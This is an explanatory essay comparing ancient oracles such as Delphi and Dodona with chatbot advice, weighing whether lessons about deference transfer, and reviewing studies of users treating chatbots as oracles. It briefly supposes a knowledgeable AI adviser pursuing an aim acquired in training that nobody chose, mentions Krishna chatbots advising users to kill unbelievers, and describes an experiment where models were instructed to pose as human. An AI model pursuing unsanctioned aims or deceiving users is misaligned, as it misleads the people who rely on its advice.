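# Oracles and AI advisers: where the history of divination misleads about deferring to AI

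## What is being compared when AI is called an oracle?

Divination is the practice of seeking hidden knowledge from signs, rituals or inspired speech, and an oracle is a person, place or procedure that gives answers through divination. Rulers in many ancient societies consulted oracles, most famously at Delphi in Greece, where a priestess spoke for the god Apollo. Since the arrival of chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers, scholars and journalists have compared asking a chatbot for advice to consulting an oracle, usually as a warning.

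Suppose a ruler wants to know whether to attack a neighbouring state, and asks both Delphi and a chatbot. At Delphi, the ruler's envoys wait for the season when the oracle sits, find a citizen of the town to sponsor them, and receive a reply through the priestess that may have several meanings. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025), a paper on blockchain design that uses Delphi as its model, notes that this ambiguity let people claim divine backing for their own political ambitions. The chatbot answers within seconds, at any hour. Its answer may discuss the neighbour's army, and may change when the ruler objects. The ruler cannot inspect the process behind either answer. But no known mechanism connects a priestess's trance with the outcome of a war, whereas chatbots learn from text that includes a great deal about armies, terrain and past campaigns. The people around the priestess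 had interests in what she said. The company behind the chatbot has interests too, and the chatbot might also have picked up tendencies in training that the company never chose.

### What counts as divination

The Roman orator Cicero, writing in 44 BC, distinguished inspired divination from divination that takes trained skill, and The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology still starts from his distinction. In inspired divination, a god or spirit supposedly speaks through a person, such as the priestess at Delphi or a medium in a trance. Reading signs starts with something in the world, such as the flight of birds, the entrails of a sacrificed animal or a comet. *Algorithmic Divination* (Lazaro, 2023) explains that a Roman diviner could look up a familiar sign in books of past observations, but had to conjecture when the books held nothing. Casting lots produces the sign on the spot, by chance.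 A Kalanga diviner in Botswana throws four pieces of ivory, each with one marked and one unmarked face, and fits one of the 16 possible results to the client's troubles. These kinds of divination overlap in practice, because the gods were reputed to be obscure and even inspired answers needed an interpreter.

Hong (2025), in *Divination*, offers two definitions. In the narrow sense, divination is communication with the divine through rituals for interpreting signs that people believe a god or spirit influences. This excludes tarot, palm reading and the Chinese *I Ching*, which need no god. In the broad sense, it is any cultural practice for obtaining information that looks implausible by the standards of present science. Hong judges a method by whether a plausible mechanism links the sign to the outcome, not by how often it succeeds. For example, a Chinese method that calculates an unborn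 child's sex from the mother's age and the month of conception is divination, but an ultrasound scan is not. Neither is guessing from the mother's food cravings, because biology could conceivably connect cravings to the baby's sex, although such guesses do no better than chance.

By this test, a chatbot that gives ordinary advice does not practise divination, because a plausible mechanism connects its training text to its answers. But a method can fall outside the category and still be useless, as the food cravings show. Hong observes that some anthropologists call algorithms "divination" to criticise them, but the label therefore doesn't help the ruler decide whether to listen.

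Some people literally use chatbots for divination. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes users on Chinese social media who write instructions that turn a language model into a fortune-teller. Participants in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) sought such readings, half convinced and half sceptical, before resigning from a job or choosing further study. This use of a new medium for an old practice is separate from the claim that ordinary AI advice resembles an oracle's. Writers on AI safety use "oracle" in another sense, to mean an AI system that only answers questions.

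A handler is a person or organization that shapes what an oracle or AI system tells those who consult it. The priest who words the priestess's reply would be a handler, and so is the company that writes a chatbot's standing instructions.

### Who draws the comparison, and what they infer from it

Anthropologists of algorithms mostly draw a lesson about responsibility from the comparison with oracles. CASTAC's *On Algorithmic Divination*, an essay on a blog for the anthropology of science and computing, likens algorithms to cowry shells and scorched shoulder blades. All of them let people deliver a verdict without appearing to be its author, so nobody in particular is blamed for a bad outcome. The essay describes a Japanese bioinformatician who found his research question by asking what a model could predict from publicly available chest X-rays, and who said that one reason for such research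 was that the information existed. Much of this is persuasive. The essay also argues that accuracy is not what is at stake in divination, and that the accuracy of machine-learning predictions about Covid mattered far less than the collective effort and hope around them. That is hard to accept for a model that estimates which patients will become severely ill, because a doctor who acts on the estimate has good reason to care whether it is right.

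Lazaro, a professor of law and society, is more interested in the claim to knowledge. In Cicero's dialogue on divination, the character Quintus defends the practice by its results and its long records, and declines to explain why it works. Lazaro finds nearly the same argument among promoters of big data, who hold that a correlation that predicts well needs no causal explanation. He also argues that predictive practices help bring about the futures they predict. He acknowledges that it is hard to find a feature common to all divination, and he limits his comparison to the reading of signs because it is the form closest to the processing of digital traces.

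In SAPIENS's *The Age of Digital Divination*, the anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas compares a judge who consults a computer about bail with one who consults a poisoned chicken about adultery. Neither judge can check the method, and Thomas concludes that such tools work best when they add to human decisions rather than replace them. He sees scale as the main difference, because much divination affects only individuals or families, while a biased policing algorithm can harm whole groups. That contrast holds for village diviners but not for the oracles that kings consulted, where one answer could send an army to war.

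The best-known version concerns chatbots. Keane and Shapiro, an anthropologist and a law professor, wrote in *Deus ex machina* (2023) about "godbots", programs that answer moral questions in the voice of Jesus or Krishna. They argued that people tend to see something divine in a program that answers with certainty when nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers, so they hand over moral decisions that they ought to make themselves. Because human beings can alter the program, whoever controls it gains power over the people who obey it. Cicero had feared the same of charlatan diviners. Some Krishna bots had already advised users to kill unbelievers and to support India's ruling party. Keane added, in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?*, that users need not believe in any god, as long as they sense that the machine surpasses human beings.

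With the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari, Keane has since emphasized opacity itself more. Their article, carried by Fortune as *The GPT Oracle* (2026), gives the example of the Ram Shalaka, a Hindu oracle in which the user puts a finger on a random square of a 15-by-15 grid and a fixed counting rule then picks out a verse of scripture. They argue that the answer gains authority because nobody can say how the chance element connects with it, and they think the inscrutability of AI works in a similar way. Their evidence for the claim about AI is thin. They cite a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 49% of messages were requests for information or advice, but people also consult doctors and encyclopedias, and the figure does not separate those who ask because the machine is mysterious from those who ask because it is often useful.

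Part of Keane and Shapiro's 2023 complaint is also out of date. They objected that chatbots gave no sources or links, and many now give both. This may help less than it seems to. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Bryson (2026) warns that the source a chatbot names may not be the part of its data that produced the answer. She advises checking the source and, on hard questions, asking several independent models, preferably from different countries.

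Researchers in human-computer interaction have begun to measure the habit of treating AI as an oracle. In one such study, *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use "oracle" for the role that users give a model when they ask it to judge or decide a personal matter for them. In *Virtually Shamans*, Hau and Krause-Jensen (2025) instead treat the user as the intermediary, who resembles a shaman travelling between ordinary life and an opaque realm.

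People who call AI an oracle draw several different comparisons, and a conclusion that holds for one may not hold for another. Lazaro compares predictive software to the reading of signs. The godbot argument relies on a comparison between chatbots and inspired speech, and the argument from opacity relies on a comparison with the casting of lots.

### When a lesson transfers

An argument from analogy needs more than a list of resemblances. Written out, it has roughly this form:

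1. In divination, some feature F brought about some outcome L.
2. AI advice also has feature F.
3. Nothing else about AI advice prevents L.
4. Therefore AI advice will tend to bring about L.

Most writing on AI oracles focuses on the second premise. The first, that a feature produced an outcome, is just as easy to get wrong, because the two can occur together without one causing the other. The warning about charlatans is that a hidden person gains power over those who obey, which depends on a handler who can change the answers. Godbots have such handlers, so the warning applies to them. The lesson that a ruler loses nothing by ignoring the oracle depends on the answers being worthless, so it doesn't apply to any source that contains real knowledge. The common reply that AI, unlike an entrail, contains real knowledge therefore refutes only the lesson about ignoring oracles.

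Many of these cases depend partly on whether the source is informative, meaning that its answers are correlated with the truth, so hearing them should change one's estimate. Suppose a ruler puts the chance of victory at 50%. Drawing a lot that comes up "attack" half the time, whatever the state of the armies, should not change that estimate. But if an adviser recommends attack in 80% of winnable wars and 30% of unwinnable ones, a recommendation to attack should raise it to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73%. That adviser is still wrong fairly often, so an informative source is not necessarily reliable. A source may also be informative about the size of an army but worthless about its commander's next move.

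A system has aims of its own if it has a stable tendency to steer outcomes in ways that neither its user nor its developer intended, whether or not it is conscious. A chatbot that a company tunes to sell something does not qualify on that basis, because the aim belongs to its handler, the company. Each of the two features can be present or absent, which gives four cases.

| | No aims of its own | Aims of its own |
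|---|---|---|
| **Uninformative** | The poison oracle of the Azande in central Africa, in which a fowl's survival or death answers the question | A Mesopotamian court diviner who reads omens in the king's favour |
| **Informative** | An ultrasound scan that shows the sex of an unborn child | A knowledgeable AI adviser that pursues an end it acquired in training and that nobody chose |

The Mesopotamian case fits only loosely, because the omen has no aims and the man who reads it does. If the diviner counts as the handler and the omen alone as the source, the case moves to the left-hand column. The AI adviser in the table can't be moved this way, because by description no person holds the aim. It takes evidence to establish whether any existing system fits that description, and whether divination in general belongs in the top row, as assumed here. A source in the left-hand column isn't necessarily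 safe, since a handler can still use it for his own aims. A forged ultrasound image can mislead people just as a bribed priest can.

People trust a speaker when they believe the speaker has competence, meaning he or she is in a position to know, and goodwill, meaning he or she does not intend to mislead or exploit them. They judge competence to try to tell whether a source is informative, and goodwill to try to tell whose aims it serves. They have to make both judgements from the outside, usually with little evidence. A speaker can easily have one quality without the other. A neighbouring state's ambassador knows more about its army than anyone at the ruler's court but has strong reasons to misreport it, while a loyal old friend may wish the ruler well and know nothing about it.

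The harm a mistaken judgement does depends on how the ruler uses the answer. Deference means adopting a source's answer in place of one's own judgement, rather than weighing it as one reason among others. A ruler who weighs the ambassador's account against scouts' reports may learn something even from its distortions, but a ruler who defers to the ambassador in effect lets the neighbour decide whether there is a war. Institutions can require deference. Among the Azande, a man who wished to avenge a killing could not act until the poison oracle had authorised him. Institutions can also leave the role of deference unsettled. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes a local government in the United Kingdom that used machine learning to build risk profiles of children from data about their parents. Its staff disagreed over how far the software should inform social workers' decisions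 and how far it should replace them.

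## Were oracles really uninformative, and whose aims did they serve?

The usual contrast between oracles and AI advisers assumes that oracles knew nothing and that the people who ran them made them say whatever was convenient. Checking that assumption requires evidence of what people asked and what they were told. The evidence for Delphi is poor, because many of the famous answers come from writers who lived long after the events and wanted a good story. The classicist Joseph Fontenrose tried to separate the trustworthy reports from the rest in *The Delphic Oracle* (University of California Press, 1978).

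### What Delphi's answers were about

Fontenrose sorted 535 responses attributed to Delphi into four categories. He called a response Historical if the earliest writer to report it was alive when the Pythia, the priestess who spoke for Apollo, supposedly gave it. Quasi-Historical responses belong to historical times, but only later writers report them. Legendary responses belong to the age of myth, and poets and storytellers made up the Fictional ones.

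Only 75 of the 535, or 14%, are Historical. Raphals, who compares divination in ancient Greece and China, lists them all by topic. She classes 48 of the 75 (one with a question mark) as questions about cult, meaning the organization of worship. For example, cities asked whether to found a festival or which god should receive a sacrifice. She classes only seven as about war, and two more as about both cult and war. A few fit no pattern, such as the Roman emperor Hadrian's question about Homer's birthplace and parents.

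Fontenrose also compared what the responses said with how long it took for someone to write them down. As Kindt explains in *Revisiting Delphi*, the responses that writers recorded early were mostly plain statements about the past or present. The ambiguous predictions appear mostly in accounts of events that happened long before the writer was born. In one, the Pythia tells Phalanthus of Sparta that he will win a city when rain falls from a clear sky. He despairs until his wife, whose name means "clear sky", weeps over him, and that night he captures Tarentum. Pausanias tells this story more than 800 years after the supposed event. A writer who knows how a story ended can easily compose a prophecy to fit it, so riddles like this are very weak evidence that anyone at Delphi foresaw anything.

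Peter Green, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 1979, thought Fontenrose had decided the matter in advance. Fontenrose rejected almost every response from about 750 to 450 BC, when the oracle's prestige was highest. But few writings from those centuries that mention the Pythia survive, so his definition excludes nearly everything she said then, whether dull or extraordinary. Fontenrose replied in the Review later that year that no verifiable response from any oracle resembled the ones in Herodotus, the fifth-century historian who supplies many of the best stories. He added that nobody could verify Herodotus's reports from those reports alone.

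Green's objection is half right. Fontenrose's definition depends on when an answer was recorded, not on what it said, so his finding that promptly recorded answers were ordinary isn't circular. But extending that finding to centuries with almost no prompt records is a guess, though a reasonable one. Even if Green is right about the early responses, they do little for the oracle's reputation as a prophet. In the predictions he defends, Delphi encouraged King Croesus before his defeat and discouraged the Greeks before they beat the Persians.

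One Historical response does look like a successful prediction. In 431 BC the Spartans asked whether to go to war with Athens. According to the historian Thucydides, people said that Apollo promised them victory if they fought with all their strength. They won 27 years later. However, if they had lost, anyone could have said they had not fought hard enough, and a coin toss would have had an even chance of picking the winner.

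### What people asked at Dodona

A better sample of ordinary questions comes from Dodona, a sanctuary of Zeus in north-western Greece, where people scratched their questions on sheets of lead, usually folded them, and left them behind. According to *Materialist Insights* (2026), a study of the sheets as objects, they measure about 4 by 1.25 inches and date mostly from the fifth and fourth centuries BC. Another chapter of the same book, *The Lost ‘Instructions for Use’ of the Dodonaean Lamellae* (2026), reports that scholars published about 4,000 new texts in 2013, about 1,500 of which contain useful information about the questions. About 4,000 more sheets are still unpublished.

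Most of the questions needed only a yes or a no, and fewer than 2% were political. About one person in five asked whether to marry. Others, including slaves, asked about illness, unpaid loans and the paternity of children. *A Catalogue and Summary of Published Questions by Individuals and Responses* notes that those planning a journey mostly wanted to know whether a sea voyage would be worth the trouble. In translations from Cambridge University Press, a woman called Nikokrateia asks which god she should sacrifice to to recover from her disease, and the people of Dodona ask whether somebody's impurity has caused a storm.

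These questions make large-scale fraud at Dodona unlikely. A priest probably had little to gain by rigging the answer to a stranger who had travelled a long way to ask about a marriage. But because the priest had no connection to the stranger, he probably didn't know the right answer either. Some people asked only whether it would be better to do what they had in mind. Unless they explained the plan aloud, nobody at the sanctuary could have known whether it was a good one.

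Nobody can calculate how often Dodona was right, because almost none of the answers survive. *The Lost ‘Instructions for Use’* suggests that the answer to a question about marriage was very probably yes. An oracle that habitually says yes can be right quite often and still be uninformative. If it approves nine out of ten good matches and nine out of ten bad ones, its approval doesn't change the chance that a match is good.

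Some anthropologists would say that this misses the point of divination. Hong quotes Martin Holbraad, who thinks divination would be an "astonishingly bad" way to gain information and concludes that diviners are not really trying to provide it. Hong thinks they are, and the lead sheets support him. A person who asked Zeus about a stolen pig presumably wanted to know what had happened to it. Hong also argues that people's use of oracles for centuries doesn't show that the oracles were accurate, since physicians bled their patients for centuries too, although the treatment usually did little good and often did harm.

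### Did Delphi collect the news?

The best-known argument that Delphi was well informed is that its visitors brought news. Envoys came from all over the Greek world, and many had to wait there together because the Pythia held full consultations on only about nine days a year. They presumably talked about wars, harvests and the coasts they had sailed along. On this view, the priests listened and could then offer better guesses than a visitor would make alone. The World Economic Forum's *Hidden women of history* (2019) puts the Pythia at the centre of a "knowledge economy" that gathered information and passed it on as advice.

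In Chalke Festival's *Delphi*, a chapter on the oracle, the historian Michael Scott partly accepts the clearing-house thesis. He thinks Delphi was something of an information centre from the sixth to the fourth century BC, but points out that it received little more news than other places when people first consulted it. The thesis might therefore explain how Delphi stayed successful, but it can't explain how it became so.

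Fontenrose and Green disagree about almost everything else, but both reject the idea that the priests ran an intelligence network. Green objects that it treats sincere believers as cynical propagandists. This objection works against a deliberate intelligence network but not against a more modest version of the thesis, because a sincere priest who had just heard about a famine might let the news influence his advice without noticing.

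The topics of the questions are a more serious problem. News from abroad would help with wars and new colonies, but hardly with deciding which god should have an altar. Travellers' knowledge would have mattered most for founding colonies, but Raphals lists only two Historical Delphic responses about colonies, compared with more than 20 Quasi-Historical ones.

One of those two allows a rough test of the clearing-house thesis. In 426 BC the Spartans asked Delphi about founding Heraclea, near the pass of Thermopylae and not far north of Delphi. Thucydides reports that Apollo told them to go ahead. The neighbouring Thessalians then attacked the settlers repeatedly, and harsh Spartan governors drove people away. A well-informed adviser so close by might at least have warned the Spartans about the Thessalians. One bad answer proves little, but the thesis would lead us to expect good advice on this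 question.

### Eclipses, and advice in the form of omens

Some diviners elsewhere could predict real events. In the seventh century BC, scholars who watched the sky for the Assyrian kings could often warn that a lunar eclipse was possible, or assure the king that none was coming. Lunar eclipses recur in cycles, and Mesopotamian observers kept records long enough to use them. The best-known cycle lasts 223 lunar months, or about 18 years. Chinese court astronomers under the Han dynasty used a cycle of 135 months. Solar eclipses were harder to predict, because each one is visible from only part of the earth.

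This knowledge did not extend to what an eclipse meant. By Hong's test of a plausible mechanism, announcing that an eclipse threatens the king is divination, but forecasting the eclipse from earlier ones is not. The same scholar could do both, so the king had good reason to trust him about the date but no reason to trust him about the danger. The Assyrian court nevertheless acted on such warnings, sometimes putting a substitute on the throne for a period after an eclipse and then killing him. Accurate forecasts may even have made the interpretations easier to believe, without being evidence for them.

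Treating an eclipse as advice could be disastrous. In 413 BC the Athenian general Nicias, who was losing a campaign in Sicily, refused to retreat for 27 days after a lunar eclipse and lost his army.

Omens could also carry ordinary political advice. After a solar eclipse in 178 BC, Emperor Wen of the Han dynasty issued an edict accepting blame and inviting frank criticism of his government. An official who told an emperor that taxes were too high was taking a risk. He could make the same complaint more safely by saying that Heaven had sent the eclipse because of them. The emperor might then learn something true about taxes, although the eclipse had nothing to do with them. Plutarch, a priest at Delphi in the first century AD, similarly thought that the oracle's veiled answers in earlier times had protected the Pythia from the powerful people who consulted her.

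In 1950 the sinologist Hans Bielenstein argued that the number of omens recorded under a Han emperor reflected how dissatisfied his officials were. If he was right, an emperor could have learned something about opinion at his court by counting the omens. But later officials compiled the histories in which these omens appear, so the pattern may also reflect the compilers' opinions of dead emperors.

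A faction that wants a rival dismissed can cite an eclipse as easily as an honest critic can, and the eclipse doesn't help the emperor tell them apart. He would do better to ask who is interpreting it and what that person knows about taxes, but presenting the advice as Heaven's discourages him from asking.

### Divination as intuition

The classicist Peter Struck finds a different kind of knowledge in divination. In *Divination and Human Nature* (2016), he argues that when Plato, Aristotle and later ancient philosophers explained divination, they were trying to account for knowledge that arrives without conscious reasoning. He also argues that much of what they called divination is what people now call intuition. For example, a seer who has accompanied many armies might sense that the soldiers are about to break, without being able to say how he knows, and believe that a god has told him.

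This is plausible for some diviners. Nicias's chief seer, Stilbides, was also one of his best soldiers, and his intuitions about a battle may well have been worth hearing. But Struck's evidence is mostly about what philosophers thought, and a theory of how prophetic dreams work does not show that dreams came true more often than chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that intuition deserves trust only where events follow regular patterns and people have had a chance to learn them through practice and feedback. A military seer might sometimes have met those conditions, but the Pythia of Plutarch's day would not have met them for most questions. Plutarch describes her as a woman from a poor peasant home who came to the role without special knowledge.

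Intuition cannot affect the outcome of a fairly drawn lot, although it can influence how a diviner interprets the result. So Struck's account supports, at most, listening to experienced people, and it gives no reason to value their hunches more when they are presented as prophecy.

### Whose aims the answers served

The priests at Delphi may have had great influence over the oracle's answers, but the evidence doesn't show it. No ancient source makes clear whether they only wrote down the Pythia's answers, put them into verse or made them up. In the popular picture, the Pythia is a priestess who breathes fumes from a chasm and raves, and the priests turn her noises into whatever verse suits them. Fontenrose argued instead that she gave clear answers herself. Scott notes that no source before the first century BC mentions a chasm beneath her, and that the image of the raving priestess comes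 largely from Roman and hostile Christian writers.

Green adds that accusations of deliberate fraud at Delphi were rare, even among early Christian writers. This is weak evidence of honesty, because some of those writers blamed demons for the Pythia's words and had little need to accuse her of fraud. Sincere belief does not rule out cheating either. Green quotes the classicist E. R. Dodds, who observed from the history of spiritualism that convinced believers can do a remarkable amount of cheating in good faith.

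The clearest case of manipulation comes from Herodotus. Sparta had two kings, and in 491 BC one of them, Cleomenes, wanted to depose the other, Demaratus. Some people doubted that Demaratus was the son of the previous king, Ariston, and the Spartans asked the oracle at Delphi whether he was. Cleomenes won over an influential Delphian called Cobon, who persuaded the Pythia, Perialla, to answer that he was not. Demaratus lost his throne. When the plot came out, Cobon fled Delphi and Perialla lost her office. People usually call this a bribe, although Herodotus mentions persuasion here, not payment.

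The aim was entirely human, since Cleomenes wanted one false answer about one rival, and Perialla needed no purpose of her own beyond whatever Cobon offered or threatened. Cleomenes also had to involve other people, who could talk. To uncover the plot, a suspicious Spartan only had to find out who had approached whom, and could have started by asking who stood to gain. This didn't require understanding how prophecy worked.

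The case gives less reason to think such inquiries succeed quickly. Herodotus does not explain how the plot came to light, and its discovery did not put Demaratus back on the throne. Plots that stayed secret would have left no story, so there is no way to tell what share of plots people discovered. The story itself is also open to doubt, because Herodotus was probably born a few years after 491 BC, so Perialla's answer is not Historical by Fontenrose's rule. Anyone who rejects the riddles because writers recorded them late should be a little cautious about the bribe as well.

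An oracle that serves a human aim can still have large consequences. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* mentions another story, in which Athenians corrupted the Pythia to influence Sparta. In Herodotus's version, an exiled Athenian family paid her to tell every Spartan who came to Delphi that Sparta must free Athens. The Spartans eventually sent an army and drove out the Athenian tyrant.

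Sometimes the people who consulted the oracle used it for their own political ends. In 356 BC Philip of Macedon and the Chalcidians, a league of Greek cities, consulted Delphi about their treaty. Green suspects that by then such consultations were conscious propaganda. He draws on another historian, Ernst Badian, who argues that believers can explain away any number of false answers but will stop asking an oracle about politics once they see politicians manipulating it in public.

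Around 352 BC Athens devised a way to consult Delphi that made the answer much harder to manipulate. The assembly wanted to know whether to allow farming on some land sacred to the goddesses Demeter and Kore. It had the two possible answers written on separate sheets of tin, which officials were to roll up, wrap in wool and shake in a bronze jar. They would then seal one sheet in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar, and envoys would ask the Pythia at Delphi only which jar to choose. Since she could not know which answer each jar held, there was little point in bribing her. But the procedure also kept her from using anything she or the priests knew about the land, so her choice could not be informative.

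### How much an oracle could know

An oracle's answer could reflect the world only through what somebody involved already knew. The rest came from chance, habit or somebody's interests. The exact version of this point is the data-processing inequality from information theory. If an answer *A* depends on the world *W* only through the knowledge *K* of the people who produce it, then I(*W*; *A*) ≤ I(*W*; *K*), where I(*X*; *Y*) measures how much learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Ritual, verse and the casting of lots can lose or distort what people know, but can't add to it.

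Oracles therefore gave no information about the future beyond what ordinary human foresight could supply. The main exception was the prediction of eclipses, which relied on astronomy. Oracles could sometimes be informative about the present, when a priest had heard the news or an official knew that people hated a tax. Their information was limited to what the people behind them knew, but those people could know things that a ruler did not. An emperor who ignored every omen might have missed criticism that nobody dared to put to him plainly.

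The premise that oracles knew nothing is therefore slightly too strong. Oracles spoke for their handlers in some answers, but this is unproven for most, and at Dodona it is hard to see what the handlers would have wanted. When somebody did corrupt an answer, other people could recognize the purpose. A ruler who doubted an oracle could, at least in principle, question the people who produced its answers, and those people knew everything the oracle knew. The company behind a chatbot can't offer the same check, because the chatbot learned from text that contains far more than anyone at the company knows.

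## Why were oracles trusted, and is AI trusted for the same reasons?

Much of an oracle's appeal was that nobody seemed to have produced its answers, though a ruler who doubted them could question the people who had. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer bases his explanation of divination on this appearance in *Why divination?* (2020). If he is right, people might trust AI advice for the same reason, since a chatbot's answer also seems to come from nobody in particular.

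### A verdict without an author

Boyer observes that diviners in many societies make a show of the fact that they did not decide what they announce. He calls this ostensive detachment. A diviner may throw pebbles and read the pattern, or examine the entrails of a sacrificed goat. People often have reasons for wanting us to believe what they tell us, and we allow for that. When an answer seems to come from the pebbles, listeners see less need to allow for anybody's interests. Boyer thinks this is enough to give divination an advantage over other sources of information.

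The advantage matters most when somebody stands to lose from the answer. Boyer's essay *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion* describes the kind of case that arises in villages like the one in Central Africa where he did fieldwork. A man has been exhausted for a long time, and a woman has had several miscarriages. Both have seen doctors, and everyone accepts that something is wrong with their bodies. The villagers still want to know why it happened to these two people, and they suspect witchcraft. If a cousin accuses a neighbour, the neighbour's family will ask what the cousin has against him, but nobody can suspect a diviner's pebbles of a grudge. The diviner's verdict also gives the villagers one account to agree on, and almost everyone loses very little by accepting it, the exception presumably being the person it blames.

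Mercier and Boyer (2021), in *Truth-making institutions*, extend the explanation to oaths, ordeals and trial by jury. They argue that these institutions appeal to the mental habits people use to decide whether to believe each other. They add that individuals can use the institutions strategically, to get others to accept a self-serving version of events. An institution that appears disinterested is therefore useful to people with a stake in the outcome. Cleomenes needed Delphi to say that Demaratus was illegitimate, because the Spartans would have taken the claim as a rival's word if Cleomenes had made it himself.

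Even when detachment is genuine, it is evidence that an answer is impartial, not that it is true. A fairly thrown lot, like the Athenians' sealed jars, keeps out people's knowledge along with their interests. People might confuse impartiality with truth because impartial testimony usually is better testimony. If we could remove a human witness's bias, we would still have what the witness saw, but the pebbles provide no such observation.

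Detachment is probably not the whole explanation either. Hong accepts it as one cause of trust, but he also emphasizes that people report an oracle's successes more readily than its failures, which makes the practice look better than it is. Unlike detachment, which could impress someone who had never seen divination before, selective reporting depends on a community that tells stories about past consultations.

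### How often people ask chatbots for a verdict

Cheng and colleagues divided the subjective personal questions people ask chatbots into four tasks. For each task, they described one way of asking that treats the chatbot as an oracle and another that leaves the judgement to the user.

| Task | Oracle use | Non-oracle use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: tells the user whether a friend's message means she is upset | Contextualizer: lists several ways to read the message |
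| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: rules on whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: explains what might make such criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: sets the user's fitness goals | Strategist: describes ways of working out fitness goals |
| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: composes an email asking for an extension | Editor: shortens an email that the user has drafted |

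An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorted users' messages into these eight roles or a ninth category for everything else, such as coding and factual questions. The researchers first applied it to two public collections: 60,376 messages from WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, which dates from 2026. Most messages fell into the ninth category. In both collections, more than 90% of the messages that asked for help with understanding or judging were oracle requests, compared with about 45% of those about choosing what to do. In ThoughtTrace, men made more oracle requests than women, and people under 34 made more than older people.

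The 90% figure is less alarming than it looks. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as an oracle request, while asking for a list of common reasons for procrastination does not. Hardly anyone uses the second phrasing with a friend, so by this standard most people also treat their friends as oracles.

In WildChat, the interpreter and evaluator roles grew over time relative to the other roles, but only the interpreter role's growth remained statistically significant when compared with all messages. A longer record comes from 52 Americans who donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose over that period, with a correlation of r = 0.80 between date and share. The rise was therefore quite steady, since a perfectly steady one would give a correlation of 1, but the correlation doesn't measure how large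 it was. Requests for interpretations and decisions both rose, while requests for strategies fell.

Most donors misjudged how they used AI. Before uploading their histories, they ranked the roles in which they used it, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. They placed decision-maker fourth on average, but it came first in the data. They placed deliberator second, and it came second to last. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most frequent uses, the donor ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for non-oracle roles. After seeing the results, 23 donors said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Nineteen planned to use it less as an oracle.

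Some of this gap may come from the wording. The researchers described the two kinds of use to donors as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather see themselves in the second. Fifty-one of the 52 donors accepted the analysis as accurate, but that is also weak support for it, because people are known to readily accept personal profiles that a machine or an astrologer produces for them. Their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence because the researchers showed them examples of their own messages.

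Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified by using ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters, and 52 of those finished. The results therefore describe committed users willing to share their records, not the public. The rise might also reflect better models, which make it more reasonable to ask for a decision.

The AI judge is another source of error. Two experts sorted a sample of 219 messages, and each agreed with the judge more than 70% of the time, compared with 11% for random sorting. They agreed with each other about as often, so the categories are probably hard to apply. Random mistakes would not create a steady rise, but if people have learned to write shorter and blunter messages to chatbots, the judge might mistake that change in style for a change in attitude. The study also didn't record what people did next, so it can't show whether they deferred to the chatbot.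 Someone can ask a chatbot whether to resign and then ignore the answer.

### Impartial or warm?

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment on why people make such requests. Each of 520 Americans discussed a difficult personal decision, such as one about work or a relationship, with an AI model (GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). Some knew that their partner was an AI. Others believed it was another participant; the researchers had instructed the models to pose as human and delayed their replies to make this convincing. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, 20.0% of messages were oracle requests, and about 65% of people made at least one. Among those who thought they were talking to a person, the figures were 11.1% and 51%.

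Boyer's account would predict this difference, because a machine appears to have no stake in the decision. Earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite supports this explanation, since it found that people expect AI to be more objective than humans. However, the experiment can't separate this explanation from others. Participants may have thought that AI knows more than a stranger on a survey site, or found it rude to demand a decision from the stranger. The models also wrote differently when they played a human, so their replies may explain part of the difference.

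Detachment does not explain another result as easily. Before the conversation, people in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI, and an AI judge rated the metaphor's warmth. An increase of one standard deviation in warmth was associated with 55% higher odds of making an oracle request. If people trusted AI only because it seemed impersonal, those who saw it as a friend should have been more wary of it, as they would be of a friend with opinions. The result is only a correlation, and people who like AI may use it more for everything. But it suggests that people can trust AI both because it seems to have no interests of its own and because it seems to care about theirs. People could trust a thrown lot only for the first reason, although a kind diviner could add the second.

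Some reasons for consulting AI have little to do with either. In *Divination by Prompt*, people who use chatbots for fortune-telling said that it was free and that they could ask embarrassing or silly questions without owing anyone a favour. One user would never have asked a human fortune-teller which celebrity to follow. These reasons for asking don't show that the person believes the answer.

### What fortune-telling users count as accuracy

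Fortune-telling is useful for studying trust because a birth date contains practically no information about whether someone will pass an exam. If people trust a prediction based on a birth date, something other than its accuracy must explain their trust.

*Divination by Prompt* examined 232 posts and 23,340 comments on Xiaohongshu, a social network also known as RedNote, about fortune-telling with the Chinese model DeepSeek. It also drew on interviews with 26 users and six professional diviners. About 43% of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings and 18% expressed disbelief, while the rest were neutral or unclear. These proportions describe people who chose to discuss the subject online, and striking successes may be overrepresented because they make better stories.

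Users mostly called a reading accurate when it fitted what they already knew about themselves. A finance student was impressed that DeepSeek recommended a career in finance. Another user was struck that its reading matched their change of school in fourth grade. The study attributes much of this to selective memory for the details that fit and to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept general statements as specific descriptions of themselves.

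One interviewee's boyfriend, who often drove through yellow lights, drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he would get a ticket. She said the answers almost always matched what happened. Sometimes DeepSeek told him he was fine, sometimes that he would get a ticket, and sometimes that the police had seen him but were too lazy to act. Most drives presumably end without a ticket, so a forecast of no ticket, like a habitual yes at Dodona, can often be right without being informative. The answer about lazy police protected DeepSeek's reputation even better, because the boyfriend could never find out whether the police had seen him and done nothing.

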